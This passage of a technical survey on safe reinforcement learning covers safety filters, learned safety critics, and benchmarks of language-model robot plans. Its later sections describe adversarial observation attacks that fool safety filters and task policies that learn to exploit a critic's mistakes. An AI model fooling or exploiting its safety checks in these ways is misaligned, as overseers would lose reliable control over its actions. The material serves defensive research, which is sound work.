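| 4 | E | 3 − 2 = 1 | from F | to F | yes |
| 4 | H | 1 − 2 = −1 | from D or G | to D or G | no |

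In round 2, F is known to be safe, but the rover would have no known safe way back from it. From F it could go to E, which leads only back to F, or to G, whose value could still be as low as −1. Once the rover has measured C, it knows that G is safe, so F becomes acceptable even though the rover hasn't been there yet. The rover never accepts H, whose true value is 2, because the measurements nearby can't rule out −1. It therefore stops with seven of the eight cells.

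Real measurements contain noise, so SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value of each state, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from measurements at other states. It next measures the state with the most uncertain estimate among the safe states that might enlarge the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state that measurements of accuracy ε could show to be safe. The number of measurements needed grows at least in proportion to the size of the safe region and to 1/ε².

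Their Mars experiment did not use the settings in the theorem. The algorithm takes the lowest plausible value to be √β standard deviations below the estimate, and the theorem requires

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular r can be, γ measures how much t measurements can reveal, and t is the number of measurements so far. For δ = 0.05 and t = 525, this comes to more than 480 standard deviations. The team set β to 2, or 1.4 standard deviations. The simulated rover explored over 80% of the safe area in 525 measurements without attempting a forbidden slope. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method, but it is evidence for a much bolder algorithm than the one in the proof.

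### Moves that can slip

SafeMDP assumes that every action has one known outcome. DORA-S, a variant of DORA, relaxes this assumption by letting the robot's moves slip at random. It also needs neither smooth safety values nor a set of states known to be safe, but it allows some failures and assumes that the robot can start again after each one.

The designer sets a budget Δ for the share of runs that may end in contact. DORA-S adds a risk charge to each move,

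−λ log(1 − p),

where p is the rate of contact observed so far for that move. After a run with a contact, the algorithm raises λ, and after a run without one it lowers λ slightly. In the warehouse, the robot could drive through a zone where people pick goods or take a longer way round. Without a budget, about 31% of runs ended in contact. With a budget of 30%, the average rate was 27%, and with a budget of 2% it was 1%. The average cost of the route rose from 22.4 to 34.0 between these two budgets.

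Arief and colleagues point out that the robot keeps to the budget only on average and exceeded some intermediate budgets in individual tests. The robot also has to make contact with things to estimate p. That is tolerable if it bumps into boxes, but it's unlikely that anyone would approve it for a zone with people in it.

### Planning only with what the records support

Some agents cannot risk any failed experiments. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and could not replan after a failure. The paper's method learns only from records of successful plans, each showing the full state before and after every action.

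From these records, a program builds an action model, which states when each action is possible and what it changes. The program assumes the worst about both:

- an action requires every fact that was true each time someone took it;
- an action changes only those facts that changed in at least one record.

In one example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there, and delivers it to C. With only this record, the program concludes that driving from A to B requires the package to be at B. It drops this unnecessary condition when given a second record. Until then, the planner can't send the truck from A to B when the package is at C, although the real truck could make the trip.

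Every plan the planner does find will work. The learned conditions include all the real ones, so each action in the plan is possible. The predicted outcomes are also correct, even though the records may not reveal every effect of an action. Suppose an action closes a door, but the door was already closed every time the action was recorded. The program misses this effect, but it also lists "door closed" as a condition. The planner therefore uses the action only when the door is already closed, so the prediction is still correct.

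In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove that the model their method learns allows every plan that any safe model consistent with the same records would allow. If a solvable task has no plan in the model, the only remedy is therefore more records. Stern and Juba's original method learned each action separately for each object, so a model learned with eight blocks was useless for nine. The newer method learns general rules instead, such as the conditions under which any truck can drive to any location.

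Stern and Juba also calculate how many records are enough. With probability 1 − δ, the planner solves all but a share ε of the solvable tasks if the number of records is at least

(2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. The new tasks must come from the same source as the recorded ones. The truck's world has 12 actions and two variables with up to four values. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 3,600 records, although this world has only 12 states. In practice, far fewer may do. On twelve standard planning domains, Juba and colleagues recovered the true model from at most two records each.

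Learning is harder when an action's effect depends on the circumstances. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. They prove that learning a useful safe model of such actions can take exponentially many records. Learning becomes feasible if the designer can set a small limit on the number of facts that trigger an effect.

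When the records leave an action's effects ambiguous, their algorithm allows the action only where its outcome is certain. For example, if an action sometimes sets off an alarm, and the records leave an open window and a low battery as possible triggers, the model allows the action only when neither is present, when both are, or when the alarm is already ringing.

"Safe" in this work means only that the plan will do what the model predicts. The model does not represent whether the result is harmful, but a designer can combine it with a safety predicate, because any path to a marked state that a planner finds in the learned model also exists in reality. This guarantee requires complete, error-free records and actions that always have the same effect in the same state.

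### Traps that nobody could have foreseen

An agent facing two unmarked doors can only guess which one has a fatal drop behind it. The planner with a limited lookahead has the same problem at the forked path.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, these agents eventually act as well as is possible from wherever they are. This requirement is modest, since an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by acting as well as is possible there. The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way to obtain almost maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually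 either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

The proof shows that an agent that has to do well in every computable environment must try everything again and again. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 1,000 attempts. Its experience would be consistent with an environment in which attempt 1,001 brings maximal rewards forever. The agent cannot ignore that possibility, so it must try again. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

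An agent can avoid this result by giving up on some possibilities. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can get a reward of 0.5 per step or try an action that gives no reward until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent is right to stop, even though it may miss a large reward.

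SafeMDP avoids the problem differently, by assuming that similar states are similarly safe. This assumption rules out most of the environments that the theorem requires an agent to consider possible.

### Asking for help

A mentor can supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, it is likely to let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given what it has learned. They prove that the probability that Mentee lets the mentor act falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

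Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards and permanent traps, with a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. On average, it earned more reward than the mentor and also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its own decisions have no safety guarantee, since it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and walk into a trap while pursuing a reward.

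*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) addresses that second danger. In its setting, an agent receives T inputs in sequence and responds to each by either acting or asking a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all the inputs, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of inputs that lead to questions to approach zero as T grows.

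The agent can generalise from one input to another because the mentor's answer for an input x′ is almost as good for a similar input x. Using that answer for x lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of inputs, tending to zero, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

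As an example of their construction, suppose L is 1, and the agent faces a million random inputs between 0 and 1 but can ask only 1,000 questions. The range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action out of two. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the agent has to guess in the rest and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

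The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not fatal. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, which keeps the number of wrong predictions low. It also asks whenever the input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the predicted action, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake.

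For inputs described by n numbers, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs, the regret is about 0.01 with 100,000 questions for n = 1, and about 0.5 with 720,000 questions for n = 10. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for an agent with many sensors, unless a few numbers capture everything that matters.

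The comparison also scores the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs. If the agent's earlier action led to an input where every response is dangerous, as when a car has accelerated too close to a wall, the mentor's score suffers as well, and regret does not reflect the mistake. Plaut and colleagues posed an open problem about the harder case, where actions have lasting consequences and the agent has only one attempt.

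## Learning safety estimates from data

A designer who cannot write a safety predicate can often still recognise a failure. Nobody has a simple rule for the joint angles and speeds at which a running four-legged robot can keep its balance, but a sensor can detect that it has fallen over. A program can learn to predict falls from enough recorded examples. Its predictions can then replace the predicate, although they come from a statistical fit and may be wrong about any particular state.

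### Turning failures into a predicate

The usual tool is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the chance of future failure after an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one while a simulated robot practised an easy task, then used it to limit the robot's actions on a harder one. Let c be 1 if action a leads directly to a failure state and 0 otherwise. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the critic satisfies

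Q(s, a) = E[ c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. If the action causes a failure, its value is 1. Otherwise its value is that of the next action, reduced by the discount factor γ. With γ = 1, Q is the probability of failure. With a smaller γ, it is the expected discounted failure, which gives less weight to failures that come later.

A threshold ε turns the critic into a predicate. An action passes if Q(s, a) < ε, and a state counts as safe if at least one action passes. In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, the robot picks only from the actions that pass, or takes the least risky action if none pass. Their four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 metres per second, roughly a third as often as a robot without a critic.

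As with the safety value function, discounting can hide a disaster that is certain but some way off. Suppose a boat reaches a fork in a river. One branch leads over a weir, and the boat's engine is too weak to bring it back once it has entered. With γ = 0.7, an accurate critic gives these values along that branch:

| Position | At the fork | 1st cell | 2nd cell | 3rd cell | 4th cell | 5th cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
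| Steps until the boat goes over | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value of moving on | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the critic accepts the action that enters the branch and rejects actions only one step later, when every action leads over the weir. The same threshold rules out an otherwise harmless action with a 30% chance of immediate failure. With γ = 0.99, the critic would reject entering the branch, but it would still accept an action that leads to certain failure more than about 160 steps later.

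Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough threshold solves this in a deterministic system. If every unsafe state leads to failure within H steps, the threshold has to be γ^H. For the boat, H is 5 and the threshold is 0.168, just low enough to rule out the branch. But with γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the threshold falls to about 0.005, which few neural networks can reliably distinguish from zero.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the problem by giving every failure the same cost, no matter how late it occurs. All six values in the table would then be 1.

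### Whose mistakes the critic counts

The critic's value depends on the next action, a′, so the designer has to choose which policy selects that action. If the car is at speed 5 and the wall is in the 11th cell ahead, a driver who always brakes stops in time, so the risk is zero. A policy that picks uniformly at random from the three actions brakes five times in a row with probability 1/243, so its risk is above 99%. Both figures are correct, but only the first shows that the crash is avoidable.

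A task policy usually performs poorly at first. If the critic's estimates are based on this policy staying in control, it marks many recoverable states as dangerous. The filter then keeps the policy away from those states, so the policy never gathers the experience that would correct the critic. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads a few times, concludes that such roads are dangerous and stops practising on them. With an instructor ready to take the wheel, the beginner could keep practising there.

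Srinivasan and colleagues had already noticed that a critic trained on the behaviour of all past policies becomes too pessimistic, because reckless actions often followed cautious ones in the data. They therefore trained their critic as if the task policy took only the actions that the critic allows. Recovery RL, a 2021 method, added a separate recovery policy to take over in dangerous states, but its critic still estimated the safety of those states from what the task policy would do.

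In Zhang and colleagues' method, DEA-RRL, the critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy. The safest policy's risk is never higher than the task policy's, so every action that passes the threshold under the old critic, which evaluates the task policy, also passes under the new one. With an exact critic, a deterministic system and the threshold γ^H, the filter excludes exactly the unsafe states.

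The team trained both critics on two million recorded transitions of simulated robots that had to reach a goal without touching any hazard. They then attached each critic, with its recovery policy, to task policies that had learned with no regard for safety:

| Robot | Critic assumes | Reward | Violation rate | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | no filter | 12.6 | 75% | – |
| | task policy | 5.5 | 12% | 55% |
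| | recovery policy | 10.6 | 0% | 28% |
| Car | no filter | 16.7 | 73% | – |
| | task policy | 0.1 | 3% | 61% |
| | recovery policy | 8.2 | 3% | 33% |
| Four-legged robot | no filter | 17.0 | 91% | – |
| | task policy | 0.8 | 0% | 99% |
| | recovery policy | 13.3 | 0.2% | 78% |

The critic that assumed the car would follow the task policy kept it safe largely by preventing it from doing anything useful. In the simplest of the five tasks, neither critic allowed a violation, but this one overrode 42% of steps and the other overrode 1%.

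The two methods also treat actions missing from the data differently. One experiment separated the effects by changing only Recovery RL's critic, so that it assumed the recovery policy. This version was much less restrictive than the original but still intervened more than DEA-RRL, so the choice of assumed behaviour explains much, but not all, of the difference.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It studies systems in which a regular controller and an emergency controller act at the same time, as when an automatic brake works while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. The emergency controller chooses the action that does best against the most harmful regular action. The paper measures safety by Λ, the factor by which the chance of survival shrinks with each step, so a system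 with Λ = 0.99 has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. Assuming the worst makes sense when nothing can stop the regular controller, but it is needlessly pessimistic for a filter that can replace the proposed action.

### Rules that depend on the past

In the video game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. A designer might require it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up, but the current state does not include the time since the pickup. RECREG adds a small automaton to the state, which for this rule is a counter with 31 values. Breaking the rule then means reaching a failure state, which a safety critic can learn to predict.

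RECREG learns a task policy and a backup policy together. At step t, it allows the task policy's action if switching to the backup policy from the next step on would keep the probability of failure below a small limit ε_t. The limits add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. For a total risk of 5% over 100 steps, each limit could be 0.05%.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the probability of failure then stays within ε for any task policy, provided that the backup policy's risk from the starting state is below ε. This bound seems too low by a factor of up to two. If the first step carries a risk of 0.9ε whatever the system does, the backup policy can still qualify, and the later limits can add almost another ε. A designer who wants to guarantee a failure probability within ε can halve both the limit on the backup policy's initial risk and the later limits.

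The remaining difficulty is to find out how risky an action is, which RECREG does in one of three ways:

- with known transition probabilities, a program computes the risk, and the limits hold from the first step of training;
- with a model estimated from experience, the limits hold with high probability once the system has tried every action in every state often enough;
- without a model, a critic estimates the risk over a fixed number of steps, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

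For the estimated model, the required number of trials of each action grows as the number of states times (H/ε_t)², where H is the number of steps within which danger must appear. With 100 states, H = 10 and a limit ε_t of 0.05%, that is about 40 billion trials per action, before constants and logarithms. Dangerous actions must be tried this often too, so the theorem does not guarantee safety while the system collects its data.

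In practice, RECREG did well with far less. It reached the required safety in almost all of a set of small test worlds, with exceptions mainly in the larger ones. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out earlier failures. With known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, another shield with formal guarantees, in all four worlds where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. It earned 0.995 to ProbShield's 0.966 in a simplified Pacman, and 26.3 to 19.0 in a bomb-avoidance game.

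In Seaquest, RECREG estimated the risks by simulating the game in a learned neural network model. It scored higher than the methods it was compared with and rarely broke the rules. Its guarantee applies to these runs only if the network predicts the game accurately.

### A filter trained inside a learned model

A learned model lets a filter make its mistakes in simulation, but the model is unreliable wherever it has little data. The method that Thomas and colleagues proposed for this problem uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states and assumes the worst of them:

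Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over s′ in the predicted set of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

If the set always contains the true next state, Q never overestimates an action's value, and an action with a high enough value must be safe. In the experiments, however, averaging the predictions of several models worked better, probably because using the worst case made the learner too cautious to explore.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, treat uncertainty as something to avoid in its own right. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, then repeats these steps:

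1. Train several neural networks to predict the next state. Where they disagree too much, treat the model as uncertain.
2. In simulation, train a filter that keeps the system away from both failures and uncertain regions.
3. Test the filter in simulation and continue training until it passes.
4. Train the task policy with the filter switched on, partly on the real system, and add the new data to the records.

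The new data reduce the model's uncertainty in more places, so the next filter can allow a larger region. This region grows much as SafeMDP's safe set does, but without a known bound on how quickly safety can change from place to place.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and certain region. Leaving the region gives a reward of −1/(1 − γ) and ends the run. If the system stays inside for T steps, the total discounted reward is (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ), so a designer can convert the filter's value into a time to failure. With γ = 0.99, a value of zero means the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps.

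The team tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated two-legged walker with a 17-dimensional state. Over ten training runs per task, it had at most 1% as many failures as each of three other learners, and it failed at most once per run on the cart. The team counted failures only after every method had received its initial data. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the safety methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker, but a learner with no safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

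Eisele and colleagues state the main limitation, which is that the filter keeps the real system safe only to the extent that the model is accurate where it appears certain. The region where the model was certain also grew less on the walker than on the cart, and the walker's performance soon stopped improving. A safe region that grows by gathering data at its edge has far more edge to cover in the walker's 17 dimensions than in the cart's four.

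### Learning only from records

A learner cannot safely practise near misses in a busy strait, but years of ship movements are on record. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) presents BCRL, a method that learns from such records alone. BCRL also lets the designer accept a limited amount of harm, which suits tasks where perfect safety is impossible.

BCRL first learns two functions without considering the task: V(s), the lowest expected future cost from state s, and Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in that state. The predicate classifies a state as safe if V(s) ≤ δ, where δ is the remaining budget, and allows an action if Q(s, a) ≤ δ. A state that is safe for a ship with a large remaining budget can therefore be unsafe once the ship has used most of it.

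Subtracting each cost from the budget works when every action has one outcome, but chance can make the remaining budget impossible to meet. Suppose a ship has a budget of 3, and an action leads with equal probability to open water, where V is 0, or to a crowded lane, where V is 4. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 2, so the action is allowed. If the ship ends up in the lane, no action there fits a budget of 3. BCRL instead updates the budget to

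δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ.

In the example, the new budget is the lowest possible cost plus the unspent margin of 1. This gives 1 in open water and 5 in the lane, which still averages 3. The ship always has an allowed action, but its budget is larger when it has bad luck. The guarantee therefore limits the average cost over many voyages, not the cost of any single voyage.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 standard tasks, with three training runs at each of three budgets. Its average cost was within the budget on all 38, which none of the four competing methods achieved. But staying within the budget on average did not make every run safe. On one task in which a robot presses buttons, the average cost was 0.79 of the budget with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have gone far over.

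The method's theorem also assumes that the policy takes only allowed actions. In the experiments, the team did not check each action. They trained the policy on combinations of states, budgets and actions that satisfied the rule, and found that this was enough to keep it within budget.

The shipping test used about two years of traffic data from the Singapore Strait and the most congested fifth of the recorded situations. A simulated ship had to reach its destination without coming within 555 metres of another vessel.

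| Pilot | Voyages with a close encounter | Destination reached | Average distance from the captain's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

The last three are earlier methods that can also adapt to different budgets, but they avoided other ships partly because they failed to complete the voyage. BCRL offers the best compromise, but its advantage over the captains is only slightly larger than the three-point spread between training runs. The other ships also followed their recorded movements and could not react, so the test does not show whether BCRL would do better than a captain in real traffic.

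### Rules from experts, terms from images

People can sometimes state a safety rule that no sensor can check directly. For example, "Do not hold a sharp object close to a person" is a clear rule, but a camera records only pixels. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the rules to experts and train a network to judge whether the rules' terms hold in an image. They argue that the institution responsible for the robot should still decide what is acceptable.

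The NEUPRO system uses an existing vision model to find the objects in an image. A small network then gives each relevant statement a value between 0 and 1. If "the robot is holding the scissors" has value 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" has value 0.8, the system multiplies them to get 0.72 for the whole condition. The negation of a statement with value x has value 1 − x. When several objects could break the same rule, the system combines their results with a smooth version of the maximum.

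Because all these steps are differentiable, the network can learn from labels that only mark whether a scene obeys a rule. Training adjusts the values of the individual terms until the rule's output matches the labels. The designer can then reuse a term such as "close to" in other rules, and a person can see which terms led the system to classify a scene as unsafe.

The team also released REASON, a set of images of a real robot with seven safety tasks, such as holding an object above a laptop or pointing one at a person. NEUPRO judged 92% of scenes correctly across all the tasks. Two general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, scored 55% and 48% even with the rules in their prompts. Both were small, with 9 and 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might do much better. Ordinary image classifiers, trained separately for each task, scored between 79% and 98%, and NEUPRO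 matched or beat them on every task.

A harder test used pairs of scenes with the same layout but different objects, where only one scene in each pair was dangerous. The dangerous scene had a cup instead of a towel above a laptop, or a sharp object instead of a blunt one near a person. NEUPRO made no mistakes. Without the rules, the larger vision-language model labeled almost every scene safe, so it was correct on 96% of the towel scenes and none of the cup scenes.

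At 92% accuracy, NEUPRO misjudges about one scene in twelve, so it cannot guarantee safety. It cannot report a violation if the experts forgot the relevant rule or the vision model missed the object. Because it works from a single still image, it cannot tell a cup that is about to fall from one at rest, and it may miss a knife that is hidden by a hand but visible to another camera. The test sets were small, with only five images for each of the eight terms that the team checked individually. The experiments measured how well the system judged images, and no robot acted on the results.

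### Too few failures to learn from

A safety critic has little to learn from when failures are rare in its training data. If one episode in a hundred ends in failure and each lasts 1,000 steps, only one transition in 100,000 shows a failure. A critic that always predicts zero risk is then almost perfectly accurate on the data, but it never warns of a failure. In use, this defect appears as failures that follow a series of low risk estimates.

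The recorded failures may also be too similar. Zhang and colleagues found this in data from an ordinary learning agent, which kept making similar mistakes as it improved. They added a million transitions from random actions for variety, and kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. They report no test without these changes, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

Eisele and colleagues did run such a test. Dyna-SAuR starts many of its simulated runs from states in earlier runs that went wrong, and from states in especially successful runs, where too strict a filter would do the most harm. When the team used only ordinary starting states, the cart failed more often and earned slightly less reward. If the model is accurate near the point of failure, this is the most convincing remedy, because a simulation can produce as many failures as the designer wants.

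### Unfamiliar states and actions

A neural network critic outputs a risk estimate for any action, including actions never tried. Suppose seven untried actions in a state each carry a risk of 0.5, and the critic's estimates are drawn uniformly at random between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest estimate will be about 0.28 on average. A recovery policy that minimizes estimated risk will pick that action because the critic underestimates its risk. The Bellman equation then carries the error back to earlier states, so the critic underestimates their risk too. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this problem in their proof by assuming that the training data cover every state and action met later. They listed the problem as future work.

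BCRL and DEA-RRL both avoid asking the critic about untried actions. They estimate a state's risk from recorded actions only, with a form of regression that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. If the records contain two actions equally often, with risks of 0 and 1, ordinary regression gives 0.5. Expectile regression with a setting of τ = 0.1 minimises

0.9 (V − 0)² + 0.1 (1 − V)²,

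which gives V = 0.1. The estimate is close to the risk of the best recorded action, and the critic has not had to guess about any other.

This caution can go too far. If every recorded action in some state led to a crash, only an untried action could avoid one. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the recovery policy choose actions that are not in the data, although they train the critic only on recorded actions. A version restricted to recorded actions was unsafe.

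Dyna-SAuR handles unfamiliar states, as opposed to unfamiliar actions, by keeping the system out of them until there are more data. Its low number of failures is good evidence that this works, but the method depends on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong. If they all make the same mistake, the model appears certain and the filter lets the system enter the unfamiliar state.

### Noisy and doctored observations

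Even a perfect critic can approve an unsafe action if it receives the wrong state. When the car is at speed 4 with the wall in the 13th cell, speeding up would leave it three cells too few to stop. If the sensor places the wall three cells too far away, the car appears to have exactly enough room. The filter then allows the action and logs nothing unusual before the crash.

Random noise causes errors in both directions, but an attacker can choose the harmful direction every time. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes doctored observations as one of the most studied attacks on learned policies.

 

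*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the main framework for studying them. In this framework, an adversary changes what the agent observes but not the state itself.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether random noise is enough to cause safety violations, and uses it as a baseline for two kinds of deliberate attack. The first changes the victim's chosen action as much as possible. The second requires access to the victim's own critics, including its learned safety critic, and uses them to find the observation with the highest predicted cost or reward.

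An attacker may need only recordings of a robot behaving safely and a similar environment to practise in, which is all the attacker has in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026). The paper tests several defences. State-adversarial regularization, which trains a policy to act almost the same when its observations change slightly, reduced the harm. Adversarial training, in which the policy practises against attacks, gave inconsistent protection.

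A steady policy does not help when a small difference in the state requires a different action, as it does near the wall. The designer needs a margin there. If the sensor can be wrong by up to three cells, the filter should require three spare cells. The car at speed 4 would then have to brake, because holding its speed leaves only two. This margin protects against any error within the assumed limit, whether accidental or deliberate, but it has the same drawback as assuming a larger disturbance.

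### Policies that find the critic's mistakes

Suppose a critic wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000. A random policy would rarely take that action, but a task policy is trained to maximize reward, so if the action is a shortcut, training will lead the policy to it and reinforce it. The critic's error rate on recorded data is therefore a poor predictor of how often the combined system will fail. The typical sign of this problem is a cluster of failures in the same few places, each after an action the critic rated as safe.

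Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions if the filter lets them through early in training. The policy learns that these actions earn high rewards and keeps proposing them after the filter begins to reject them. Recovery RL credits the proposed action with the reward its replacement earns, which does not solve the problem. RECREG gives every rejected action a value of zero. Because it assumes that rewards are never negative, no allowed action can have a lower value. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task policy then converges to the best policy the filter allows, but their main experiments test the whole method, not this rule alone. The rule also has no effect until the critic classifies the action as unsafe.

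Dyna-SAuR looks for such mistakes before they can do harm by training the filter against a noisy version of the current task policy, so the filter is trained most on the states that policy tends to visit. BCRL trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, favouring those with better results. This gives the policy less opportunity to find mistakes, but also makes it unlikely to discover behaviour much better than what was recorded.

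DEA-RRL is more exposed because it freezes its critic before the task policy starts to learn. This gives the policy a stable environment, but it also leaves the critic's mistakes uncorrected, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Policies trained with the filter had violation rates of 3.5%, 9.1% and 4.8% on the point robot, the car and the four-legged robot. When Zhang and colleagues added the same filter to policies trained without it, the rates were 0%, 2.8% and 0.2%. This difference is consistent with the policies trained with the filter having learned to exploit the critic. But the paper describes the first set of rates as tests of the task policy, which may mean that the filter was off. In that case, the rates could be higher because the policies had learned to rely on the filter.

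## Checking plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan for a robot or a computer from a request in plain English, but the plan is not guaranteed to work or be safe. Engineers therefore often use the model to propose actions and a separate, simpler checker to determine which of them may run. The checker works like a shield, except that the proposed actions are steps such as "put the knife on the table". To reject a dangerous step, the checker needs a description of what makes it dangerous, which the request rarely includes.

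### A variable that records danger

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models produce dangerous plans when nothing checks their output. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The instruction is harmless, but a plan that leaves the knife on the table lets the child reach it. Putting the knife in a closed drawer achieves the same goal safely.

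Each task includes a danger variable d, which starts at 0. Some actions have a danger condition, and d rises if the condition holds when the robot takes the action. Putting the knife on the table raises d if a child is near the table and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A plan is feasible if every action in it is possible and it reaches the goal, and

a plan is safe if it is feasible and d = 0 at the end.

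A program can check a plan against the danger conditions exactly, so the verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion. The model receives the facts, including that a child is near the table, but has to work out the danger conditions itself.

The team tested 23 models, the newest of them from late 2025, on 1,044 tasks, chosen because a panel of seven models had found them difficult. These are the results for eight of the models:

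| Model | Tasks with a feasible plan | Feasible plans that were safe | All plans that avoided danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 high | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 40.1% | 55.7% |
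| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 29.3% | 45.9% |

The best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to find a feasible plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28%. Among the 18 open-source models, the share of feasible plans rose by about 27 percentage points with a tenfold increase in size, and the share of plans that were both feasible and safe rose by about 12 points. The share that avoided danger, feasible or not, rose by only 4.5 points. Larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans were feasible.

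That last measure may overrate weak planners. The benchmark scores an infeasible plan as if each action had been possible, so a plan that leaves out the hazardous step by accident counts as avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the score every time, which suggests that such accidents are uncommon. The share of feasible plans that were safe does not have this problem. In the Llama 3.1 family, it rose from 29% in the smallest model to 40% in the next, but hardly changed after that. The 29% figure is based on only about 40 plans.

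Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's share of feasible plans from 51% to 99%, and the share of those plans that were safe from 37% to 57%, but two Qwen models got worse on both measures. Dangers such as privacy violations and breaches of social norms were harder to avoid than physical ones. Even GPT-5 high planned safely on only 64% of the tasks with these non-physical dangers, compared with 87% of the tasks with physical dangers.

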